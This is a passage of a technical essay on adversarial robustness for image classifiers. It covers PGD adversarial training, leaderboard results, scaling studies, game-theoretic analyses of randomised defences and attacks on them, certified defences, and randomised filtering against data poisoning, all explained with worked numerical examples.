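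PGD can stop at a local maximum, where no small step raises the loss although a larger loss exists elsewhere. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. From these results, the researchers conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients won't find much higher losses than PGD does, though they allowed that isolated larger maxima might exist.

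Danskin's theorem partly justifies step 3. For smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case input gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because neural networks aren't smooth everywhere and PGD finds the worst case only approximately, but the loss did fall steadily in the experiments.

### Seven years of results on one benchmark

A CIFAR-10 network trained this way classified 87.3 per cent of clean images correctly and 45.8 per cent under a 20-step PGD attack, the strongest attack in the original evaluation. AutoAttack later lowered accuracy under attack to 44.04 per cent, an unusually small drop for this field.

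These are selected rows from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench as it stood in April 2026, all at a budget of 8/255:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues (published 2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best with the same type of network and no added images (2022) | 85.32% | 58.04% |
| Larger network, 50 million synthetic images (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
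| Current record: larger still, 300 million synthetic images (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The table shows roughly how much of the gain comes from game theory. The rise from zero to 44 per cent required both the min-max idea and an attack strong enough to make it work. Mądry and colleagues presented the idea as robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics they trace to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, rather than as an equilibrium calculation. Of the 30 points gained since, about 14 came from better training recipes for the same type of network. The other 16 came with larger networks and many more pictures. The simulated attacker has changed little, from seven steps of PGD for the original model to ten for the record model.

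The record is now more than two years old. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much clean accuracy models lose when they are made robust, all 98 robust models in this part of RobustBench date from 2018 to 2024. Researchers may still be making progress without submitting their models, but newer work tends to focus on smaller networks. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an add-on that raises an 18-layer network's accuracy against a combination of attacks by 4.99 points.

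An add-on called MeanSparse briefly appeared to beat the record. With MeanSparse added, the record model scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, but only 73.10 per cent under a stronger attack. Another model with the add-on fell from 72.08 to 68.94 per cent. Both lower scores are below those RobustBench gives for the same models without MeanSparse.

Scores are lower on harder image datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 42.66 per cent and a clean accuracy of 75.22 per cent. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is only 4/255, the top score on the leaderboard in June 2024 was 59.6 per cent, although Wang (2024) had already reported about 71 per cent in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* by training a much larger model on far more images. Because of the smaller budget, neither ImageNet figure can be compared directly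 with those for CIFAR.

### What more computing power can buy

The record model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether CIFAR-10 robustness is unsolved only because nobody has trained a big enough network on enough data. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures from seven image generators of differing quality, and fitted a formula to the results:

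loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. E is the loss that would remain if N and D were infinite. Better synthetic pictures lower both B and E. The formula also predicted the losses for two generators left out of the fit.

The formula predicted that, with the same amount of computing, a smaller network trained on more pictures would beat the previous record-holder. Such a network, with 79 million weights, scored 71.59 per cent, against 70.69 per cent for the old record-holder with 267 million. Using more computing raised the score to 73.71 per cent.

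Bartoldson and colleagues predict that, even with unlimited perfect data, accuracy would level off near 90 per cent. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Training the record model took more than 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extrapolates over nearly nine orders of magnitude, and it assumes that training methods don't improve. It is best read as an argument that scaling up the current method won't reach human performance.

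People also score well below 100 per cent on these pictures. The record model got 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images wrong. Three members of the research team tried to classify those images and averaged about 64 per cent. Assuming they would have got the other 7,371 right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46 per cent. They fall short because an attack on a very robust network sometimes changes what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39 per cent of those, most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, such as mistaking a horse for another animal.

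Without the invalid images, the model's score rises to 79.49 per cent and the human estimate to 96.46. For about 7 per cent of this test set, the usual budget of 8/255 therefore breaks the rule that an attack must leave the correct label unchanged. The close match between the earlier human estimate and the formula's ceiling of 90 per cent is suggestive, but three raters from the research team are weak evidence. They also never saw the images that the network had classified correctly, and the attack targeted the network's weaknesses, not theirs.

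### Best replies that never settle

When adversarial training is treated as a game between a model and an attacker, the two sides need not approach an equilibrium as training goes on, even if the model is a linear classifier. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* for a version in which the players take turns and each makes the best possible reply to the other's last move.

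Suppose the correct label is +1 or −1, and that some feature averages 0.01 for the first class and −0.01 for the second. The budget is 0.02. A defender trained on clean data gives the feature a positive weight, because it does carry a little information. The attacker replies by pushing every example 0.02 towards the other class, so the average for class +1 becomes

0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01

The defender retrains on the attacked data, where the feature now points the other way, and gives it a negative weight. Against a negative weight the attacker's best move is to push in the opposite direction, and the average becomes

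0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03

so the defender restores the positive weight, and the cycle repeats for ever. Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust when its average is no larger than the budget, and prove that each round of training reverses the sign of its weight or sets it to zero. If the data contain enough such features, the weights as a whole never converge.

An equilibrium does exist. In it, the attacker moves the feature by exactly 0.01, even though the budget allows more. This brings both averages to zero, so the defender can learn nothing from the feature and gives it no weight. The attacker then has no reason to change his attack, because changing an ignored feature has no effect. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of their game has this same classifier, with zero weight on every non-robust feature.

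The defender can reach that classifier by putting the formula for the attacker's best reply, −yε · sign(w), into her own loss and minimising the result. She then acts as a Stackelberg leader, anticipating the attacker's next reply instead of responding to the last one. Balcan and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data with 2,000 weak features like the one above and one strong feature that gives the correct label 70 per cent of the time. Taking turns produced a classifier with 100 per cent clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. The direct method scored 70 per cent on both because it relied only on the strong feature. On real images of handwritten zeros and ones, at a budget of 64/255, robust accuracy was about 20 per cent after ten rounds of taking turns and about 80 per cent with the direct method.

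Another experiment by Balcan and colleagues weakens this charge against adversarial training. The theorem assumes that the defender retrains fully in each round. In the experiment on digits, the defender took five gradient steps per round. When they cut this to one, the two methods did about equally well, and the gap grew as they added steps. The procedure of Mądry and colleagues takes one small step for each new set of attacks. If Danskin's theorem holds approximately, that step follows the gradient of the worst-case loss, which makes the procedure closer to the leader's calculation than to a game in which each side responds fully to the other in turn. The proof is a good reason not to train a network thoroughly on a fixed set of attacks before making new ones.

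No comparable theorem covers deep networks. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), which studies adversarial training as a game that changes over time, notes that earlier analyses of its Nash equilibrium used only toy models such as linear classifiers.

### An attacker who maximises the wrong number

The defender wants to minimise the number of images the network misclassifies. That number changes only when an image crosses the boundary between right and wrong, so it has no useful gradient. Both players therefore use a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, point out that this substitution is safe only for the defender.

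The substitute loss is an upper bound on the error, so a defender who keeps lowering it must eventually lower the error too. Raising it, however, doesn't necessarily cause an error. Suppose an attacker can make a ten-class network produce either of two outputs. In the first, the correct class gets a probability of 0.11, one wrong class gets 0.09 and the other eight get 0.10 each. The loss is −ln 0.11 = 2.21, but the network's answer is still right. In the second, the correct class gets 0.49 and one wrong class gets 0.51. The loss is only −ln 0.49 = 0.71, but the answer is wrong. An attacker who maximises the loss picks the first output and fails, even though the second output shows that an adversarial example exists.

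Robey and colleagues therefore give him a different target. For each wrong class j, he looks for the change δ that maximises the margin by which j beats the correct class,

f_j(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ)

where f is the network's raw score for a class, and he keeps whichever δ gives the largest margin. If that margin is positive, he has an adversarial example. If the largest possible margin is zero or less, none exists. The defender goes on minimising the cross-entropy. Since the players now have different objectives, the game is no longer zero-sum. Its guarantee still depends on finding the true maximum, which a gradient search on a neural network can't promise, so the correction removes one source of error and leaves the other.

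The method's expected practical benefit was to prevent robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then declines, as often happens in ordinary adversarial training. Robey and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and tested it with ten-step PGD. With ordinary adversarial training, robust accuracy fell from 46.74 per cent at its best to 39.90 per cent at the end. With their method, it fell only from 45.67 to 45.39 per cent. They conclude that the wrong substitute loss had caused the decline. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* attributes it instead to the network memorising non-robust features after the learning rate drops.

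The size of the effect depends on the attack used to measure it. Under APGD, a self-tuning version of PGD, the standard network declined only from 44.36 per cent at its best point to 42.62 at the end of training. The supposedly stronger attack therefore did less damage to the finished network than plain PGD, which suggests that something in the test was not working well. A defender can avoid most of the problem by saving the network at its best point, where the two methods score almost the same under APGD (44.36 and 44.32 per cent).

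The new objective also works well as an attack. On nine leading RobustBench models, it came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack with fewer steps and no restarts. But one of AutoAttack's four components, run for the same number of steps, matched the new attack on one model and did slightly better on the other eight. Correcting the game has so far explained more clearly why certain attacks work, but it has added very little robustness.

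### What the protection costs

Mądry and colleagues' wide network reached 95.2 per cent accuracy on clean images with ordinary training and 87.3 per cent with adversarial training, a loss of about eight points. The record model on RobustBench is about one point less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network listed there, but it is also much larger and was trained on far more data. *VanillaBench* cautions that comparisons across leaderboards mix the effect of adversarial training with differences in architecture. Some defenders recover clean accuracy by combining a robust network with a second one. One such pair on RobustBench is 95.19 per cent accurate on clean images and 69.71 per cent accurate under attack.

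As in the ImageNet game, whether the loss matters depends on how common attacks are. If a share s of images arrives with a worst-case attack, the ordinary network and the 2018 model make these percentages of errors:

ordinary: 5.22 + 94.78s

2018 model: 12.86 + 43.10s

The two are equal at s = 0.148, so for a defender who minds all errors equally, the 2018 model was worth using only if they expected attacks on more than about one image in seven. For the record model, the threshold is 0.015, or about one image in seventy. The headline figure for robust accuracy doesn't show this large practical improvement.

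Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that using a ten-step attack makes each round of training take nine times as much computation as a normal one. Training on one-step attacks takes less computation but can fail badly. When Robey and colleagues trained a network this way, it classified one-step attacks with 94.26 per cent accuracy, compared with 81.96 per cent on clean images, because it had learned to infer the correct class from the changes the attack makes. By the end of training, its accuracy under ten-step PGD was 1.49 per cent. Improved one-step methods avoid this failure when the attacker can make only small changes to an image. In CIFAR-100 tests in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), one of these methods had a robust accuracy of 22.68 per cent at the smallest limit on changes, against 23.78 per cent for ten-step training.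 At the largest limit, it scored zero and ten-step training scored 4.13 per cent.

Protection also fades beyond the budget used in training. The two-feature classifier above survives any change of 0.3 to its example, but a change of 0.4 takes the score from 1.02 to −0.07. Similarly, Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits was 89.3 per cent accurate at its training budget of 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but its accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger budgets. Training for a bigger budget doesn't solve the problem, because the task gets harder. In the 2025 tests on CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of ten-step training fell from 46.95 per cent at the smallest of four budgets to 11.48 per cent at the largest.

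The attacker may also measure distance differently. A limit on how much each pixel can change doesn't cover rotating a picture by a few degrees or completely changing a few pixels. *Auto-ART* (2026) presents a testing tool that applies three kinds of limit for this reason, and tests ten RobustBench models with it. The paper argues that testing with only one kind can hide a model's worst failures.

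### Proof instead of attack

The robust accuracies above are all upper bounds. A certified defence gives a lower bound by proving that no change within the budget alters the answer. For a linear classifier, the proof only requires dividing the score by the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, 1.02 divided by 2.725 gives 0.37, so no change smaller than that can alter the answer. Balcan and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to measure robustness in their experiment on artificial data.

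Deep networks tend to lose accuracy when they are built so that their robustness can be proved. One entry in the RobustBench table, a five-layer network published in 2020, has a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24 per cent. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 32.64 per cent, so the true figure is known to within half a point. But its accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73 per cent. The record model is more than twice as accurate under attack, though nobody has proved that a better attack won't lower its score.

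Randomised smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, can certify much larger networks. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the majority answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies receive the winning label, no change shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Since the defender estimates p from a sample, the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. It doesn't depend on the attacker's method, his goals or his knowledge of the defence. Game theorists have since found a place for smoothing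 too: Balcan and colleagues cite a proof by Pal and Vidal that it forms a Nash equilibrium with the one-step gradient attack in one version of the game.

The certified distance of 0.32 is much smaller than the attack budgets on the leaderboard. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so an attacker who shifts each of them by 8/255 moves the picture a distance of √3072 × 8/255 = 1.74, more than five times as far. Certifying 1.74 with the same noise would require fewer than one noisy copy in several hundred billion to disagree, which no sample could establish. With σ = 1, agreement among 96 per cent of the copies would be enough, but the noise would be as large as the whole range from black to white.

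## Does it help to choose the defence at random?

A trained network is normally fixed, so once an attacker finds a change that fools it on some image, that change works every time. A defender with several networks can instead use a mixed strategy, picking one network at random to classify each image. The attacker may know every network and the probability of each being picked, but must choose a change without knowing which one will be used.

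Suppose two classifiers both label an image correctly. The attacker can make change a, which fools only classifier 1, or change b, which fools only classifier 2.

| | Change a | Change b | Change c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| Classifier 2 | right | wrong | wrong |
| Coin flip between them | right half the time | right half the time | always wrong |

If the attacker can make only change a or change b, each classifier alone has a worst-case accuracy of zero on this image, while choosing between them by coin flip gives 50 per cent. If the budget also allows change c, which fools both classifiers, the coin flip's worst-case accuracy is zero too.

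For two classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a coin flip helps. Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of images on which the attacker can fool each classifier. Let m be the share on which he can fool either of them but never both with the same change. The error of a coin flip under attack is then

(e₁ + e₂ − m) / 2

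and it is lower than the better classifier's error only if m is larger than the difference between e₁ and e₂. If e₁ is 50 per cent, e₂ is 60 and m is 20, the coin flip has an error of 45 per cent. If m is only 5, the defender should use classifier 1 every time. Uneven odds never beat both of these options. The gain also has a ceiling, because the coin flip's error can't fall below half that of the worse classifier. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that m is hard to make large in practice, since a change that fools one network often fools another.

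### Theorems that seem to disagree

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argued for randomising in two-class problems. Their attacker incurs a small penalty λ, between 0 and 1, for each input he moves, so he moves only inputs close enough to the decision boundary for the move to change the answer. Suppose he pushes every nearby positive example across the boundary. The strip they came from now holds only negatives, so the defender's best reply is to label that strip negative. This moves the boundary, and the old attack is no longer the attacker's best response. Pinot and colleagues prove that this game has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

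They also prove that a mixture can beat any fixed classifier h₁. The defender finds the best attack on h₁, then the classifier h₂ that does best against that attack, and uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ with probability 1 − α. If α is larger than both λ and 1 − λ, the mixture does strictly better than h₁ alone.

This result depends on the attacker facing a penalty, λ, for making a change. A change that fools only h₂ succeeds with probability 1 − α, which is less than λ, so it isn't worth making. An attacker who faced no penalty would make it, and most robustness tests assume there is no penalty.

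In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) dropped the penalty on the attacker and let both attacker and defender choose at random. They prove that the game then has an approximate equilibrium if the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition. It has an exact equilibrium if the defender chooses among finitely many classifiers.

An example with points on a line shows the benefit. Half the points belong to class −1 and lie at 0. The other half belong to class +1 and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. Classifier 1 labels points left of −½ as +1, classifier 2 labels points right of ½ as +1, and each labels all other points as −1. Under attack, either classifier alone misclassifies every point. If a coin flip decides which classifier is used, the attacker has to push each class −1 point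 left or right, and either way it is misclassified only half the time. Every class +1 point is still misclassified, so the error falls from 100 to 75 per cent.

A classifier that always answers "−1" does better than the coin flip. It gets 50 per cent wrong whatever the attacker does. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove that with two classes and an attacker who pays nothing, some fixed classifier always does at least as well as a random one. To find it, the defender sets a threshold t and answers "+1" whenever the random classifier's probability of answering "+1" is above t. In the example there are only two such rules:

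- Below t = ½, the rule is "+1 if either classifier says so", and its error is 100 per cent.
- From t = ½ upwards, the rule is "+1 if both say so", which never happens, and its error is 50 per cent.

The average error over all thresholds is 75 per cent, the same as the coin flip's. This match holds for any random ensemble, so at least one threshold must have an error no higher than the ensemble's. A weighted vote among the networks can therefore match a random choice between them. Randomised smoothing can also match a defence that classifies a single noisy copy of an image, if the defender sets the right threshold for the vote.

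The argument fails with three classes. Suppose one example of each class sits at each corner of a triangle with sides of 1.8, and the attacker can move each example by up to 1. Any two examples can then reach a common spot, but all three can't. A fixed classifier must give each shared spot to one of the two classes that can reach it, so it can protect only one example in three. A classifier that chooses between those two classes at random is right half the time on all three examples, which raises the worst-case accuracy from 33 to 50 per cent. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, identify three conditions that the arrangement of the data must meet before randomising can help, and construct several artificial distributions where it helps a good deal. Meunier and colleagues note that if the classes are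 far enough apart, an optimal fixed classifier always exists.

The theorems are compatible because Pinot and colleagues penalise the attacker for each attack, while Meunier and colleagues prove that a mixed equilibrium exists but don't claim that every problem needs one. With two classes and no penalty for attacking, randomising helps only a defender who can't use the matching fixed classifier. She may have a practical reason to avoid that classifier, since taking a vote requires running every network on every image instead of just one chosen at random.

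### Random transformations, random networks and moving targets

One early defence resized and padded each image by random amounts, and another switched off randomly chosen parts of the network. The inventors of the second argued that a random network "has more freedom to deceive the adversary", according to a 2023 paper by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues. The resizing defence was among those whose accuracy fell to zero in the 2018 re-tests.

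Pinot and colleagues turned their theorem into a method called Boosted Adversarial Training. It trains one network adversarially, attacks it, and trains a second network in the ordinary way on the attacked images. The defence used the first network 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of about 8/255, they reported a robust accuracy of 55 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for the adversarially trained network alone. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 40 and 26 per cent. Clean accuracy was two or three points lower than with adversarial training. A 13-point gain would have been remarkable, since it took years of improvements to training recipes to gain about as much.

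Meunier and colleagues reported a much smaller gain. They trained up to four 18-layer networks together on CIFAR-10, attacking the current mixture and adjusting the odds of choosing each network at each step. The mixtures beat ordinary adversarial training by just over one point. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They kept the better of two runs for each set-up and said that the amount of computation required made it difficult to draw precise conclusions.

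A related idea from network security is the moving-target defence, which keeps changing a system's configuration so that an attacker is less certain what he faces and needs more resources to attack it (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense*, 2019). *MTDeep* (2017) applies this to image recognition by switching between networks of different designs. The defender has to launch her system before anyone can attack it, so she is the leader in a Stackelberg game. She doesn't know whether a given user is honest or an attacker, so she sets the switching odds to perform well on a mixture of the two.

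The attacker's options in *MTDeep* are universal perturbations, each a single pattern that he can add to any image. Each pattern targets one of six networks. GoogLeNet is 21.1 per cent accurate against its own pattern and 60.2 per cent accurate against the one for another network, VGG-19. VGG-19 is 22.2 per cent accurate against its own pattern and 46.4 per cent against GoogLeNet's. Ignore honest users for a moment, and let p be the probability of using GoogLeNet. The two patterns do equal damage when

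21.1p + 46.4(1 − p) = 60.2p + 22.2(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.38 and an accuracy of 36.7 per cent. None of the other four patterns pushes the accuracy of this mix any lower. Switching between two networks has raised the worst case by more than 14 points.

That worst case covers only the six patterns in the payoff table, all made against a single network. An attacker who knows about the switching would look for a pattern that works on both networks, like change c. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) also reduces the contest to a finite table of leading attacks and defences and solves it by linear programming, so its solution has the same limitation.

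### Attacking the average

A tester who attacks one randomly drawn network at a time will make a random defence look stronger than it is, because a different network may judge the finished image. The attacker's best change is the one that does most damage on average over the draw. If the defender uses network fᵢ with probability pᵢ, he wants the change δ that minimises

Σ pᵢ · [1 if fᵢ(x + δ) = y, otherwise 0]

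This is the average accuracy, which, like the error count in adversarial training, has no useful gradient. The usual solution is to run PGD on the average loss instead. Pinot and colleagues did this, and because they knew the exact odds, they could compute the average without sampling. It was a careful adaptive test by the standards of 2020.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that an attacker who maximises the average loss can miss a move that would lower the average accuracy. Suppose classifier 1 is right as long as the first feature stays below 1, and classifier 2 is right as long as the second does. An example starts at (0, 0), and the attacker can move it a distance of 1.2. Moving it to (1.2, 0) fools classifier 1 and halves the average accuracy. But the average logistic loss is 0.56 there and 0.62 at (0.85, 0.85), where neither classifier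 is fooled. An attacker who maximises the average loss therefore chooses (0.85, 0.85), and the tester wrongly concludes that the defence is perfect on this example.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, takes the networks one by one, starting with the most probable. For each, it treats the network as linear around the current image, finds the nearest decision boundary and steps towards it. It keeps the step only if the average accuracy doesn't rise. They prove that, for ensembles of linear two-class classifiers that all label the original correctly, ARC always finds a change that fools at least one classifier, if such a change exists. They also prove that the average-loss attack has no such guarantee.

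They then trained their own networks with Boosted Adversarial Training and measured their robust accuracy under both attacks. The budget is 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Images and network | Adversarial training alone | Random pair, average-loss attack | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 layers | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
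| CIFAR-10, 28 layers (wide) | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| SVHN, 20 layers | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 layers | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet, 18 layers | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

In every row, the random pair looks at least 11 points better than the single network under the old attack but is worse under ARC. Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the odds of choosing each network, and the pair was always most robust when the defender used only the adversarially trained one. Giving the average-loss attack random starting points and ten restarts should have made it stronger, but the first pair's measured accuracy rose from 61.10 to 62.95 per cent, which suggests that the attack may be unreliable.

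The original figures were in fact too high to be possible. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 paper, the second network in these pairs has no robustness at all, so the attacker can fool it on any image. In the CIFAR-10 test by Pinot and colleagues, the first network withstood attack on 42 per cent of images. There the attacker can fool the second network, which leaves an accuracy of at most 80 per cent. On the other 58 per cent he can fool the first, which leaves at most 20. The pair's robust accuracy therefore can't exceed

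0.42 × 80 + 0.58 × 20 = 45.2 per cent

and they had reported 55. For CIFAR-100 the same sum gives 35.6 per cent, against a reported 40.

In another of the 2022 experiments, Dbouk and Shanbhag took three networks that other researchers had trained with DVERGE, a method meant to give each network different weaknesses. An attack on one network left the other two about 87 per cent accurate. From those numbers, a payoff table like the one in *MTDeep* would predict an accuracy of about 58 per cent for an equal mix of the three. The average-loss attack reduced the mix's accuracy to 43.36 per cent, and ARC reduced it to 14.88 per cent. Changes that fool several networks at once were common, even though changes aimed at one network seldom fooled the others. I would therefore put little weight on a moving-target defence's switching odds if they come from a table of single-network attacks.

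### More than one try

Robust accuracy for a random defence assumes that the attacker gets one attempt at each image. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues state this assumption in their 2023 paper and contrast it with work from the same year by Lucas and colleagues, in which the attacker may make N independent attempts and needs only one to succeed.

The difference is large. Compare two defences with a robust accuracy of 50 per cent. One is a fixed classifier that withstands every permitted change on half the images. The other is a random classifier that is right half the time on every image. After ten attempts per image, the fixed classifier still protects half of them. The random one protects

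0.5¹⁰ = 0.001

or about one image in a thousand. Randomising therefore suits cases where a failed attempt costs the attacker something, such as a blocked account. It is a poor choice where he can resubmit the same picture until it gets through.

A defender can remove this weakness by making the draws once, in advance, and having them vote on every input. Resubmitting an image then doesn't help the attacker, because the answer never changes. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that, with enough draws, this fixed classifier's adversarial loss is closely related to that of the random one. But the defender again has to run many classifications per image, and voting lowers accuracy on images that most of the draws misclassify.

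### What later work still claims for randomness

After breaking the earlier random ensembles, Dbouk and Shanbhag proposed their own, BARRE, in 2023. Its design follows from the coin-flip formula, which favours networks of roughly equal robustness over one strong network and one weak one. In their tests, BARRE was about as robust as adversarial training and as MRBoost, an ensemble that runs all its networks on every image, but needed only a fraction of the computation. This is a more modest claim than Pinot and colleagues made, since the advantage is now mainly the reduced computation.

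Existing attacks on mixtures may also be too weak. In *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers*, Gnecco-Heredia (2023) describes two properties that such an attack should have, argues that no existing attack has both, and proposes a new attack with guarantees for linear two-class problems.

In a 2026 workshop paper, *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Hashemi and colleagues combine randomised classifiers with ensemble learning to defend against evasion attacks. Other researchers study randomisation in strategic classification, where people change their own data to get a favourable decision, as a loan applicant might. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) gives conditions under which the best random classifier beats the best fixed one, and finds that the random one needs a comparable amount of training data.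 The paper also notes that existing regulations in some fields may limit the use of random decisions.

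## Can game models keep poisoned data out of training?

A defender can also randomise before training, when choosing which data to keep. The usual protection against poisoning is a filter that discards training examples unlike the rest.

Take a simple spam filter that scores every message and puts its boundary halfway between the average scores of legitimate mail and spam. It learned from 100 legitimate messages averaging 2 and 100 spam messages averaging 8, so the boundary is 5. An attacker slips in six messages that score 60, each with the label "legitimate". The average for legitimate mail becomes

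(100 × 2 + 6 × 60) / 106 = 5.28

and the boundary moves to 6.64. Spam that scores between 5 and 6.64 now gets through.

A distance filter finds the centre of each class and discards every example that lies further from it than some cut-off. Suppose the defender knows that the true centre of legitimate mail is 2 and sets the cut-off at 10, which removes the six messages at 60. Wherever she sets the cut-off, an attacker who knows it does best by placing his messages just inside it. Here he gives them a score of 12, all six survive, and the boundary moves to 5.28. A cut-off of 4 limits him to a score of 6 and moves the boundary only to 5.11, but the defender also discards every genuine message that scores above 6.

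The damage can be much larger than in this example. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) added 3 per cent poisoned data to the training sets of linear classifiers protected by filters. The error rate rose from 3 to 24 per cent on a spam dataset and from 12 to 29 per cent on film reviews.

### Drawing the cut-off at random

Ou (2020), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Defence Algorithms Against Data Poisoning Attack*, a master's thesis, treats the choice of cut-off as a zero-sum game. The attacker chooses how far from the centre to put his points, the defender chooses the cut-off, and she loses

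E(poisoned points, cut-off) + Γ(cut-off)

E is the damage from the poisoned points that get through the filter, and Γ is the damage from losing the genuine data that the filter removes. The attacker acts first, but the thesis models the two choices as simultaneous because the defender can't tell from the contaminated data what the attacker chose, and the attacker can't foresee the defender's cut-off.

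If the defender fixes a cut-off, the attacker puts his points just inside it. She then does better by tightening it slightly, and he follows her inwards. At some distance, further tightening costs her more in genuine data than it saves, so she would rather abandon the filter, and he moves back out. Ou proves that no pair of fixed choices is stable unless the poison stops being worthwhile at exactly the distance where tightening does. Otherwise the equilibrium is mixed, and the defender draws her cut-off from several. For every cut-off r that she uses, this product must be the same:

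E(r) × probability that the cut-off drawn is at least r

In *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, an earlier version of the work, Ou and Samavi (2019) computed a defence for spam data that chooses at random between two cut-offs. It uses a loose cut-off, which removes 5.8 per cent of the data, with a probability of 51.2 per cent, and a strict one, which removes 15.7 per cent, with a probability of 48.8 per cent. A poisoned point just inside the strict cut-off always survives, while one just inside the loose cut-off survives 51.2 per cent of the time. The attacker does equally well on average with either point if the one near the loose cut-off does 1/0.512 = 1.95 times as much damage when it survives.

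On average the poison then does as much damage as it would if the defender always used the strict cut-off. But she discards only

0.512 × 5.8 + 0.488 × 15.7 = 10.6 per cent

of the data, where the strict cut-off would discard 15.7. What she gains by randomising, in this model, is genuine data.

### Gains of a point or less

Ou tested the idea on 4,601 emails and on handwritten 1s and 7s, using a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. The attacker could manipulate 20 per cent of the training data. In the main experiments, the defender started with a small clean set and used it to filter later data. The defender's score was the model's accuracy minus 0.2 points for every 1 per cent of genuine incoming data she removed.

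The table compares random cut-offs with the best fixed cut-off for two filters. The first filter uses plain distance from the centre. The second, based on principal component analysis (PCA), fits an ellipsoid to each class and is stricter in directions where clean data vary little. The last column shows the result of applying the 0.2-point rule to the accuracies and removal rates in the thesis.

| Filter and data | Random: accuracy, data removed | Fixed: accuracy, data removed | Reported scores, random and fixed | Recalculated scores |
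|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, spam | 82.7%, 0.89% | 83.5%, 8.7% | 82.6, 81.8 | 82.5, 81.8 |
| Distance, digits | 92.8%, 10.6% | 91.5%, 0.02% | 91.8, 91.5 | 90.7, 91.5 |
| PCA, spam | 87.3%, 5.0% | 88.8%, 8.7% | 86.3, 86.2 | 86.3, 87.1 |
| PCA, digits | 98.9%, 14.6% | 99.5%, 19.9% | 96.0, 95.5 | 96.0, 95.5 |

The reported scores favour the random cut-off in all four rows. In two of them, the scores don't match the figures they are calculated from, and recalculating them favours the fixed cut-off. Either the scores or the underlying figures may contain a misprint. In two further spam tests without a clean starting set, the random cut-off was ahead by 1.3 points with the distance filter and 0.5 with PCA. All these margins are small for a test set of 1,381 emails, where half a point is about seven emails.

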